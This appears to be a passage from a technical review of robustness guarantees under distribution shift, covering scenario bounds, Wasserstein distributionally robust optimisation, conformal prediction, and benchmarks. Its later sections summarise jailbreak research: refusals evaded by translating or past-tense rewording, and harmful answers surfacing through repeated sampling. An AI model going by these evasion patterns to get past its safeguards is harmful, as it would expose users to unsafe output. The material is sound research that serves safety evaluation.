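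The bound also holds if someone chooses P′ after seeing the solution. The inequality between V′ and the adversarial risk is valid for every solution and every P′ within μ, and the sample affects only the bound on the adversarial risk under P. If that bound is correct, the result therefore holds for all these P′ at once, including the worst one for the chosen solution. It also holds against an adversary who alters individual inputs by at most μ on average, because the altered inputs follow some P′ within that distance. This adversary may leave most inputs alone and move a few very far, which an adversary with a fixed radius cannot do.

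### The convex hull

Campi and colleagues test the theorem on the smallest convex region containing N points drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1, where failure again means that a new point falls outside the region. They then shift the distribution in two ways, each by the full permitted distance μ. One shift moves the probability mass in an outer ring of the disc to the disc's edge. The other moves probability mass from just inside the convex region to just outside it.

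| | N = 500 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted distance μ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Radii tried | 30 | 50 |
| Best radius r | 0.023 | 0.0061 |
| Bound on the adversarial risk | 0.1653 | 0.0498 |
| μ/r | 0.0435 | 0.0164 |
| Certified bound on V′ | 0.2088 | 0.0662 |
| V′ after emptying the outer ring | 0.0719 | 0.0259 |
| V′ after moving mass across the region's edge | 0.1178 | 0.0374 |

The confidence is 99.9% for N = 500 and 99.99% for N = 2,000. Emptying the ring wastes much of the permitted distance on moving points that were already outside the region. The other shift depends on the region that the sample produced, which the theorem allows. It must be close to the worst possible shift, since moving the points nearest the edge causes the most failures for a given distance. In both experiments, the certified bound is about 1.8 times the V′ that this shift causes.

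Of the nine percentage points between the bound and the realised 11.8%, we estimate that more than six come from the limited sample and fewer than three from Markov's inequality. More scenarios from P would reduce the sample's share. The region's edge is a little over 6 long, so about 2% of the probability lies within 0.01 of it on the inside. With N = 500, a distance of μ = 0.001 is enough to push about 6.3% of the probability across, so V was about 5.5% before the shift. The true adversarial risk at r = 0.023 was then about 10%, roughly 6.5 points below the certified 16.5%.

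### Parked cars and moving systems

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to a car park whose operator stores energy for a local community in the batteries of parked electric cars. Each scenario covers 12 time steps and specifies how much charge departing cars take with them and how much capacity is left. The operator's schedule fails if, at any step, its energy buffer does not cover the losses or the stored energy exceeds the capacity.

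They set μ to 0.001, tried 30 radii between 0.003 and 0.25, and split β = 10⁻⁵ equally among them. To test the schedules, they created 40 shifted distributions within the permitted distance and drew 10,000 cases from each. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scenarios, the average failure rate of the schedule trained against perturbations stayed below its certified bound. A schedule trained without perturbations did much worse, with an average failure rate above the bound certified for the schedule trained against perturbations with 2,000 scenarios.

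An average over 40 distributions can stay below the bound even if some of the 40 exceed it, so it is a mild test of a theorem about all of them. The test also used simulated data. The algorithm adds scenarios or raises the penalty for violations until the bound reaches a target, but it divides β only among the radii. Anyone who copies the method would also need to give each extra round its own share of β. Pantazis and colleagues describe μ as protection around the empirical distribution (the sample itself), but the proof uses the distance from P. With 24 uncertain numbers per scenario, even 2,000 draws from P form a distribution much further than 0.001 from P.

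Pantazis and Chong state the theorem for the worst distribution within μ and apply it to their trajectory regions over 25 time steps. In five experiments with 1,000 trajectories each, they fitted the regions and then tested them on 3,000 new trajectories from a system whose starting positions and disturbances had slightly different means and about 5% more spread. The failure rate stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (shapes built by adding line segments). They warn that the term μ/r can become large for bigger shifts unless the user adjusts r.

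The ratio μ/r is already substantial for this shift. With the reported μ = 0.0243, it is below 10% only if r exceeds 0.243, which is about as large as the spread of the starting positions (standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.225). The reported μ may also be too low. Under the Euclidean distance between whole trajectories, the average trajectory moves by about 0.033 within the first four states, and the Wasserstein distance must be at least that large. The reported value could still be right for another distance, such as the largest deviation at any one time. Choosing μ is evidently not trivial, even when both distributions are known exactly.

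### Where μ comes from

Outside a simulation, the theorem's weak point is μ, which Campi and colleagues assume the user knows because the training sample contains no information about P′. One of their motivating cases is a device designed with simulated data and then used in the real world. A million simulated scenarios would determine the adversarial risk under the simulator very precisely, but someone would still have to find out how far the simulator is from reality. Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues suggest calibrating μ from historical variability, which works if the next change is no larger than the earlier ones.

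Knowing how cases change can be more useful than having a value for μ. If a sensor's drift has a known maximum, for example, we can set r to that maximum and drop the term μ/r, because no case moves further than r. The ellipsoids in the previous section's flight test gave such a bound.

A the guarantee can also carry over when P′ is a mixture of several known sources in unknown proportions. If the solution fails with probability at most ε under each source, then V′ ≤ ε for every mixture. Protecting against the worst mixture tends to make prediction intervals wide. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by reweighting the cases to correct for changed inputs and training the model so that its errors have similar distributions across the sources. On six datasets, their intervals were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, but a gap of 3.2% remained between the intended and actual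 coverage.

With labelled draws from P′, a finished solution can be tested directly, without μ. If it passes on all of 90 independent draws, then V′ ≤ 0.05 with 99% confidence, by the formula for a single threshold. In the convex-hull example with N = 500, a test on 250 draws from P′ with 30 failures would certify the theorem's bound of 0.2088 at the same 99.9% confidence. These draws would not need labels, because the point alone shows whether it lies outside the region. But such a test covers only the distribution that supplied the draws, so it no longer applies if an opponent changes P′ afterwards, whereas the theorem covers every P′ within μ.

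Unlabelled inputs from P′ can reduce how many labels are needed. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about P and P′. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from P′, and the labelled sample from P then needs only the usual size for the VC dimension of the class. If a few labels from P′ are also available, *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) shows how best to weight the errors on the two labelled samples, given their sizes, the complexity of the class and the distance between the distributions.

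## What does training against a whole set of distributions add?

Distributionally robust optimisation accounts for the shift during training, whereas the certificates in the previous section account for it only afterwards. It minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions Q that the inner player can reach by moving the sample's probability an average distance of at most μ.

### A price for moving cases

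The inner player has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but duality reduces the inner maximum to a minimisation over a single number λ:

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of λμ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of [ ℓ(x, z) − λ·‖z − δᵢ‖ ].

We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. For a given λ, the opponent moves each case δᵢ separately to the point z where the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this classical formula and extends it to a larger set of distributions.

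The right-hand side is an upper bound for every λ, because the expected loss under Q is the sum of two parts. The first, the expected loss minus λ times the average distance moved, is at most the average of the maxima. The second, λ times that average distance, is at most λμ. A user who cannot find the best λ therefore still gets a valid bound. The harder part of the theorem is proving that the best λ makes the two sides equal.

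Suppose that the loss changes by at most L times the distance when a case moves. At the price λ = L, moving a case never pays, so every maximum is at z = δᵢ and

worst expected loss ≤ average training loss + Lμ.

Suppose a shop orders x units and loses |x − δ| when demand is δ. It has observed demands of 2, 4 and 9, so if it orders 4 units, its average loss is (2 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2.33. L is 1, so with μ = 0.5 the worst expected loss is at most 2.83. The opponent reaches this value by raising the demand of 9 to 10.5, which moves a third of the probability by 1.5.

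The opponent can add exactly 0.5 to the loss for every order x, so robust training changes the reported loss but not the best order. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the same result in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) for shops where a shortage costs more than a leftover.

The solution does change when L depends on x. In a regression with the absolute error |c − x·u|, where only the inputs u may shift, L is the length of x. Robust training then adds μ‖x‖, a familiar penalty on large weights, to the average loss.

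Without the limit on how fast the loss grows, the worst expected loss can be infinite. With a squared error, for example, the opponent can move a fraction 1/k of the probability by a distance of kμ, which adds roughly kμ² to the expected loss. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the expected loss has no upper bound for any μ > 0, unless the cases have a limited range.

### Adversarial training as a special case

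Now replace the limit on the average distance with a limit r on the largest distance. The opponent can no longer save distance on one case to spend it on another, so it moves every case to the worst point within r. The inner maximum becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖a‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x, δᵢ + a),

which is the objective of adversarial training when A is a ball of radius r. In classification, the opponent must also leave the labels alone. Liu and colleagues ensure this by defining the distance so that changing a label costs a very large amount.

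A limit on the average distance allows every change that an equal limit on the largest distance allows, and more. Suppose every training image is at a distance of 1 from the nearest image that the network gets wrong. An opponent that may move each image by at most 0.5 causes no errors, but one that may move the images by 0.5 on average can move half of them by 1 and cause an error on each. In the shop example, however, both opponents do the same damage, because moving each demand by 0.5 away from the order also gives an expected loss of 2.83.

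### When the objective bounds the expected loss

When P lies within μ of the sample, the expected loss under P is at most the training objective, because P is one of the distributions the opponent could have chosen. If P lies that close for all but a fraction β of samples, the bound has confidence 1 − β.

This argument holds for every x at once, regardless of which algorithm found x or how many weights the model has. But the sample must resemble P as a distribution, which is hard when the cases have many coordinates. According to Li and colleagues, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved in 2018 that a radius of order N^(−1/d) is enough for cases with d > 2 coordinates.

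Comparing volumes shows why the radius cannot shrink much faster in general. If we draw a million points from a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and surround each point with a smaller cube that extends 0.24 in every direction, each small cube has a volume of 0.48²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Together they fill at most 42% of the large cube. If P is uniform, at least 58% of its probability is therefore more than 0.24 away from every draw (measured by the largest coordinate), so the Wasserstein distance between P and any such sample is at least 0.58 × 0.24, or about 0.14. Halving the distance of 0.24 while covering the same volume would take about a million times as many draws.

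Later work avoids this by requiring only that the training objective be at least as high as the expected loss, so the ball around the sample does not have to contain P. If the worst expected loss over the ball equals the average training loss plus Lμ, this requirement is met as long as the average training loss is at most Lμ below the expected loss. For a fixed x and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits this shortfall to 0.0026 for a million draws, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, in any dimension. When L is 1, a radius of 0.0026 is therefore enough for this x, although P is at least 0.14 away.

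Extending this to all x brings back a dependence on the model's complexity, but the radius can still shrink like N^(−1/2). Li and colleagues review several such results. In 2019, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained this rate for linear models and similar structures. Blanchet and colleagues, also in 2019, required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best choice as P. Gao's 2023 result uses a refined version of Rademacher complexity.

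### Adding the shift

If new cases come from P′, the radius has to cover both the distance μ_N from the sample to P and the distance μ′ from P to P′. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius μ_N + μ′ around the sample contains P′. More training data reduces μ_N but leaves μ′ unchanged. Most of the existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as N grows. Li and colleagues point out that the method therefore corrects for overfitting but not for a lasting shift.

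Their own theorem keeps the radius fixed and compares robust with ordinary training. It measures how much worse the trained solution does under P′ than the best possible choice for P′. The cases must come from a bounded set, and the losses must be bounded and change by at most L times the distance. For ordinary training, this excess loss is at most

Lμ′ + (lowest expected loss under P − lowest expected loss under P′) + a term of order 1/√N.

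Training with radius μ reduces the first term to L·max(μ′ − μ, 0) but adds a penalty to the bound. The penalty is the largest possible increase in the expected loss of P's best choice when the distribution moves by μ. No term shrinks as slowly as N^(−1/d), because the proof compares expected losses instead of whole distributions.

The penalty can cancel the whole gain. It is at most Lμ, and if it equals Lμ, the two terms add up to at least Lμ′, the term for ordinary training. The robust bound can be lower only if P's best choice is less sensitive to shifts than L allows.

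In one example from the paper, robust training has no advantage over ordinary training. The loss is |1 − xδ|, x may be anything from 0 to 1, and every training case is δ = 1. Ordinary training gives x = 1, and so does robust training for every radius below 1. For radii above 1, robust training gives x = 0, which ignores the data.

Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing. The user sets a target for the expected loss, and training finds the solution with the smallest k such that its expected loss under every Q exceeds the target by at most k times the distance from the sample to Q. In the same example, a target of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If new cases have δ = 3, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for the other two methods. Without a shift, though, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for the other two.

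Neither distributionally robust optimisation nor satisficing is better in general. Li and colleagues simulated a shop with two products and restricted the opponent to shifts in average demand, because an unrestricted opponent would have changed nothing. When the methods were given only the size of the shift, distributionally robust optimisation did better overall than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. Satisficing could be the better of the two when the direction of the shift was known and its assumed size was much too small.

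In a second simulation, ten shops ordered stock in advance and could place emergency orders later at a higher price. Average demand rose by a distance of 4 across the ten shops, or about 1.3 units per shop if spread evenly. When stock ordered in advance was cheap and the assumed shift was too large, distributionally robust optimisation did substantially worse than ordinary training, because it kept adding stock after emergency costs had fallen almost to zero.

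### From expected loss to failure

A bound on the expected loss may only loosely limit the probability of failure. A classifier's usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the expected cross-entropy is at most 0.2, the error rate is therefore at most 0.2/0.69, or about 29%. A loss bound above 0.69 does not limit the error rate.

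To bound failure directly, one can set ℓ to 1 when the solution fails and to 0 otherwise. The opponent then either leaves a case where it is or moves it to the nearest failure. If dᵢ is the distance to that failure, the dual formula becomes

worst failure rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of λμ + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − λdᵢ).

For the evenly spread costs of the previous section, with a threshold of 0.996 and μ = 0.001, the same formula with an average over P gives 0.049, the exact worst value of V′. The earlier bound of 0.067, adversarial risk plus μ/r, follows from setting λ = 1/r and rounding every positive term in the average up to 1. This loss is hard to train on because it jumps from 0 to 1, and finding dᵢ can be as hard as finding the worst perturbation.

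Conformal prediction avoids many of these difficulties because it works with a single number per case, the model's error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of setting a threshold so that, with confidence 1 − β, new errors exceed it with probability at most ε. Conformal prediction uses one of the larger observed errors as the threshold. The distributionally robust method starts from the error that a fraction ε of the sample exceeds and adds a margin.

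If a shift changes each error by at most r, adding r to either threshold preserves the guarantee, because every error below the old threshold stays below the new one. If the user knows only how far the inputs can move, they also need a bound on how fast the model's error can change with its input, and a tight bound is hard to find for a deep network.

The margin for sampling error needs more information about P than conformal prediction does. Long and colleagues certify a margin of

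(1/g) · √( ln(2/β) / (2N) ),

where g is the lowest density of the errors anywhere in their range. For errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, with N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the margin is 0.043 and the threshold about 0.943. Exact conformal prediction picks the 85th-largest error, which averages 0.915, and does not need g. For a Gaussian distribution, whose density has no positive lower limit, the formula gives no finite margin.

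Long and colleagues therefore also try margins tuned by simulation. For exponentially distributed errors and N = 1,000, a tuned margin gives an average threshold of 2.48, compared with 2.80 from a simple version of conformal prediction and a true value of 2.30. This advantage comes from the looseness of the simple version, since the exact version gives about 2.47 by the binomial formula for ranked costs, without tuning. However, with fewer than 29 observed errors, conformal prediction gives no finite threshold at these settings, while a margin can always be added.

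They also tested thresholds on photographs with artificial blur, fog and noise. A threshold set using 1,000 clean images, meant to include the correct label in 90% of cases, did so for 87% of images with the mildest noise and 50% with the strongest. One corrected method allows every error to move slightly and 2% of them to move arbitrarily far. For the mildest motion blur, it met the 90% target in all 200 trials, but the median prediction contained 6.8 labels. The comparable distributionally robust method listed all 1,000 possible labels in 34% of trials, because its margin pushed the threshold above the largest possible error. Long and colleagues used knowledge of the shift to set the allowances, choosing them so that another method reached its target on mildly corrupted images.

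### Neural networks

Training against an average displacement does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained this way still lost robust accuracy late in training. They attribute this to sampling error and account for it by letting the opponent reweight the training images after moving them. Images with a high loss then count for more, up to a limit γ on the relative entropy.

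With this larger set of distributions, the training objective bounds the expected loss for all weights at once, with a confidence of at least

1 − (4/ρ)^B · e^(−γN).

B is the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover all possible cases. If the average displacement is at most μ, then ρ = μ/(1 + D), where D is the largest distance between two cases. The theorem doesn't require a bound on the slope of the loss or a simple model. A companion theorem covers the expected loss under attack, provided that the displacement allowed in training exceeds the radius of the attack.

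For images, however, the confidence is far below zero. In the experiments, γ is 0.1 and the displacement is 8/255 of the colour range, so ρ is about 0.016 even if we ignore the labels. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, B would have to be below about 900 for the confidence to be above zero. Liu and colleagues argue that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and cite an estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional unit cube would take about 10³⁹ such balls.

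The training algorithm also only approximates the theorem's objective. It searches for harmful images in ten gradient steps and adjusts the penalty λ, raising it when the images have moved too far on average. It then reweights each batch. Since the search may miss the worst images, the computed objective can be too low to serve as a bound.

The measured results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 are more encouraging. The table shows the network's accuracy on test images. The attack takes ten steps and changes each colour value by at most 8/255.

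| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack, best point | Under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Average displacement | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Average displacement and reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Reweighting more than halved the decline compared with adversarial training. It also gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, 44.1% compared with 41.6%. But plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, gave a higher accuracy than reweighting reached at any point. Strengthening the reweighting by raising γ from 0 to 0.2 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 80.4%.

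### Learned optimisation algorithms

In some problems, a computer can find the inner maximum exactly. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) tune the step sizes of algorithms such as gradient descent. Each training case is an optimisation problem, and the loss is how far the algorithm is from the optimum after a fixed number of steps. For given step sizes, the inner maximum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers.

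The radius controls how much the training data matter. As it goes to zero, the method picks the step sizes with the lowest average loss on the training problems. When it is large enough, the method picks the step sizes with the best worst-case performance over the whole class of problems, regardless of the training data.

If the ball contains P, the solution's expected loss is at most the lowest average training loss plus Lμ. This is because the x with the lowest average has a worst expected loss of at most that average plus Lμ, and the robust solution's worst expected loss can't be higher. Ranjan and colleagues also show that the solution's expected loss never exceeds the best worst-case value. Both bounds require the global minimum, which their training may not find. The basic guarantee, that the objective bounds the expected loss, holds for any step sizes.

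The radius that Ranjan and colleagues certify is of order N^(−1/q), where N is the number of training problems and q is the number of quantities that describe a run of the algorithm. For ten steps on a smooth problem, q is 89, so halving the main part of the radius requires 2⁸⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁶) times as many training problems. They call the bound conservative, and in their experiments they choose the radius by cross-validation instead.

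On logistic regression problems like those in training, the step sizes with the lowest average loss solved the most problems. On problems with rescaled features, they solved almost none to a relative accuracy of 10⁻³, while the robust step sizes solved all of them. The guarantee for shifted problems is weaker than this result suggests. It covers distributions within the certified radius of the sample, but sampling error may already take up that whole radius, so the guarantee may not cover any shift.

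### Choosing the radius

Cross-validation picks the radius that works best on training cases held out in turn, but the ball of that radius may not contain P. In the 20-dimensional cube, for example, a radius of 0.01 may give the best solution although P is at least 0.14 from the sample. The held-out cases also come from P, so they don't show how far away P′ is. For any fixed radius, an exactly computed objective still bounds the expected loss for every distribution within that radius of the sample, but P isn't guaranteed to be one of them.

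Separate data can restore this link for a finished solution. Fix x and a price λ, and for each test case δ compute

φ(δ) = max over z of [ ℓ(x, z) − λ·‖z − δ‖ ].

By the easy half of the duality argument, the expected loss under any P′ within μ′ of P is at most λμ′ plus the expected value of φ under P. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, so does φ. With 10,000 test cases and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

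expected loss under P′ ≤ average of φ on the test cases + 0.027 + λμ′.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of coordinates or the radius used in training, so the user may tune that radius freely on other data. Li and colleagues credit Azizian and colleagues (2023) with a related argument that applies to training itself. A larger λ lowers φ but raises λμ′, and the user can try ten values of λ by dividing β by ten. The value of μ′ still has to come from outside the data, and for a neural network the user needs a proven upper bound on φ.

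## How do the bounds compare with measured robustness on shifted data and in large-scale use?

Using the transfer rules requires a limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one, and nobody knows that limit for photographs or text. But researchers can collect shifted inputs and measure how much robustness trained models lose on them.

### Robust image classifiers on shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 image classifiers trained to be robust. They attacked the classifiers on images with 23 different shifts, using the kind of perturbation each classifier had been trained against. Eight of the shifts are test sets that other researchers had collected separately, and 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They also attacked the classifiers on the original images, using six kinds of perturbation that most had not met in training.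 They ran about 60,700 evaluations with an attack that is roughly 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the networks lost on average. The ceilings in the last two columns are extrapolations.

| Training data and perturbations | Loss on shifted images | Loss under new perturbations | Ceiling on shifted images | Ceiling under new perturbations |
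|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per colour value | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per colour value | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

Some shifts did far more damage than the average. In the first row, fog cost 30 points and changed contrast 32.

Li and colleagues conclude that improving robustness on the original images brings diminishing returns, because more robust networks lose more percentage points under shift. The best CIFAR-10 network's robustness fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% over the two kinds of shift, and a much weaker network's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. However, the two networks kept a similar share of their original robustness, 57% and 58% respectively.

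For most of the image shifts, a network's robust accuracy after the shift is close to a linear function of its robust accuracy before it, with an R² above 0.9 (where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit is worse for noise, fog and contrast, and worse still for these shifts when the weaker networks are left out, so the prediction is least reliable for the strong networks that a user would choose between. One training method fell from 22nd on the original images to 57th after the shifts, while another rose from 70th to 3rd.

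Perturbations with a larger radius or a different norm also follow the trend, with an R² above 0.7. For spatial distortions of CIFAR-10 images, R² is close to zero, so robustness to small changes in colour values barely predicts robustness to distortion.

The ceilings come from extending each line to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. For CIFAR-10, that is almost 30 points above the best network's accuracy, and the line may not stay straight that far out. Three training methods already score 9 to 16 points above the line for new perturbations.

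Users may not need labels to find such a line. Li and colleagues found that the rate at which two robust networks agree under attack follows a similar trend, with an R² of 0.99 on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 under impulse noise. The method worked for these two shifts, but the impossibility results for domain adaptation imply that no such method can work for every shift.

### What the transfer rules would have predicted

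Under the total variation rule, a network's failure rate under attack can rise by at most the distance between the distributions of the old and new images. The measurements are consistent with this rule but show that it helps little. Under Gaussian noise, a network trained with one method lost 46 points of robust accuracy, so the distance must be at least about 0.46. The same limit applies to every other network, although the average loss was only 9 points. The rule can't account for this variation because the distance doesn't depend on the network.

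The rule based on adversarial risk takes the network into account, but it is useful only for small shifts. Suppose a change in lighting moves every colour value by a tenth of its range, or 25.5/255. For a network tested at a radius of 8/255, the term μ/r is then about 3.2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

When the perturbations are new, the distribution of images stays the same but the assumption about the perturbation set A fails. A bound for A also covers every subset of A, but some of the new perturbations lie outside A. The networks in the second row of the table were trained against changes of Euclidean length 0.5. One of the new tests changes each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, which gives a length of up to 1.74. The larger changes probably explain part of the 42-point loss.

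None of the bounds predicts the straight lines. The lines are a pattern among networks that people have trained, and a bound that holds for every possible network cannot reproduce them.

Good accuracy on shifted images does not imply robustness to an adversary either. A method that led a public ranking for corrupted images classified 83.5% of the shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack.

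### Language and multimodal models

Studies of text models find the same dependence on the perturbation set. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a spam filter trained against one kind of character change with one trained against every kind in the test. The narrowly trained filter was at most 2.3 percentage points worse on five related changes, but 19.8 points worse when look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. The test set had 300 messages, so the 2.3-point gap is about seven messages and could be chance, while the 19.8-point gap is too large to be chance.

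*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank or grade texts. Training against word changes consistently helped against other word changes, but not reliably against inserted passages, and in some cases more training was associated with less robustness. *CHASE* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of training examples for a language model's refusals. With the same training procedure, examples from a single family of attacks reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, while a more varied set reduced it by 43.2%. Training on a single family worked well against that family and poorly against the families that differed most from it.

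*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, and their robustness often carried over better to a new kind of attack. But attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computing power, even against adversarially trained models. Measured robustness therefore applies to one amount of attacker computing power, whereas adversarial risk, as defined here, assumes an unlimited amount.

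Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, discuss models that refuse a request accompanied by an optimised attack but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of natural language. Adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but not far enough to reach ordinary rewordings. To widen this coverage, they train on prompts from a text generator, and they report substantially higher robustness than with earlier methods.

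Hu and colleagues justify the method with a transfer bound. If the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M, the expected losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 2M times the average total variation distance between the two kinds of prompts. As with the earlier use of this rule, nobody has measured that distance. The training also departs from the theorem. Its loss is a difference of two log-probabilities, which has no natural limit M, and the perturbations have no maximum size, only a maximum number of search steps. The training prompts are not random draws from the generator either, because Hu and colleagues generate 1,000 prompts per topic and keep the 16 most effective. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the measured improvement, though the improvement may be real.

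Robust training can even make a model worse at handling natural changes in its inputs. Many multimodal systems process images with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds that an adversarially trained version did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation. Part of the reason may be that developers usually make CLIP robust with a short round of adversarial training at the end. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) finds that this greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and that adversarial training from the start largely avoids the loss.

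### Ten thousand tests without a failure

A developer who can test a finished model on fresh cases from the setting where people will use it needs no transfer rule. If the model passes n independent tests, the formula for a single threshold gives, with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ 1 − β^(1/n).

For n = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.00138, which allows about 1,380 expected failures in a million uses. One failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound only to 0.00167. Certifying at most one expected failure in a million uses would require the model to pass 13.8 million tests, or three million if 95% confidence is enough.

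The bound is an upper limit, and the true V may well be zero. But without further assumptions, 10,000 passes cannot justify a smaller bound at this confidence, because a model with V just below 0.00138 would pass all 10,000 tests with a probability slightly above one in a million.

If V is one in a million and the uses are independent, the expected number of failures in a million uses is one, but the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

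### Uses that fail together

The expected number of failures is V times the number of uses, whether or not the uses are independent. Correlation affects how the failures are spread out. Suppose V is 0.001 and a service handles a million uses a day, so it averages 1,000 failures a day. If the uses fail independently, nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. If they all fail together when a shared component breaks, and it breaks on one day in a thousand, there are no failures on 999 days and a million on the other.

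Tests that fail together count as fewer independent observations. A developer who runs all 10,000 tests on one day has a 99.9% chance of missing the broken component. Spreading the tests over 100 independent days gives only 100 observations of the component, so the certified bound is 0.129, compared with 0.00138 for 10,000 independent tests.

### Choosing a model on the test set

The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the test cases to build or choose the model. If the developer tests 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and picks one with no failures, dividing β by 1,000 keeps the certificate valid, as it did for a list of radii. This raises the bound only from 0.00138 to 0.00207.

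The bound is much weaker if each result influences the next model. Suppose a developer tests a model, sees only the number of failures, changes the model and tests again, for up to 40 versions. Each result is one of 10,001 possible numbers, so for a given way of responding to results, about 10,001³⁹ models could be the last version. Dividing β by this number gives a bound of about 0.037, or at most 37,000 expected failures in a million uses. This is a worst case, and ordinary development probably weakens the bound less. But if the developer can see the test cases, no bound of this kind holds, because a model could store the 10,000 correct answers.

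Developers can also adapt their defences to the attack used to measure robustness, such as AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore accepts outside evaluations that use attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated robustness. Testing on new images would not solve this problem, because the same attack would miss the same kinds of failure.

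### Asking again

Language models usually pick their words at random, so the same query can get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. V is the average, over queries, of the probability that a single answer is harmful. Suppose this probability is 0.00138 for every query. A user who asks the same question 1,000 times then has a 75% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If instead 0.138% of the queries always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, repeating a query does not change whether the answer is harmful. V is the same in both cases, so a test with one answer per query cannot distinguish them.

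*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that many queries have a small but positive probability of producing a harmful answer. The study put 313 harmful queries to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per query, but not after 1,000.

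Another language model judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if all 10,000 answers to each request were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was below this level, at least for that model's answers, but some of the 74% may still be false alarms.

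The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance about another, and a user who retries will often change the wording.

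### Estimating rare failures with fewer answers

If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has only about a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is half of that, or one in 10,000. Their results matched those of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

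The estimate is correct on average, but it is not an upper bound. If the altered model rarely gives some harmful answer that the original does give, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model back in at each word or word fragment. But even if half of the mixture comes from the original, a weight can reach about a million after 20 words or fragments, which is too large for Hoeffding's inequality to give a useful bound. Their comparison with direct sampling also leaves out queries for which 10,000 direct answers contained no harmful one, so it supports estimates of around one in 10,000 but not the smallest ones they report, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

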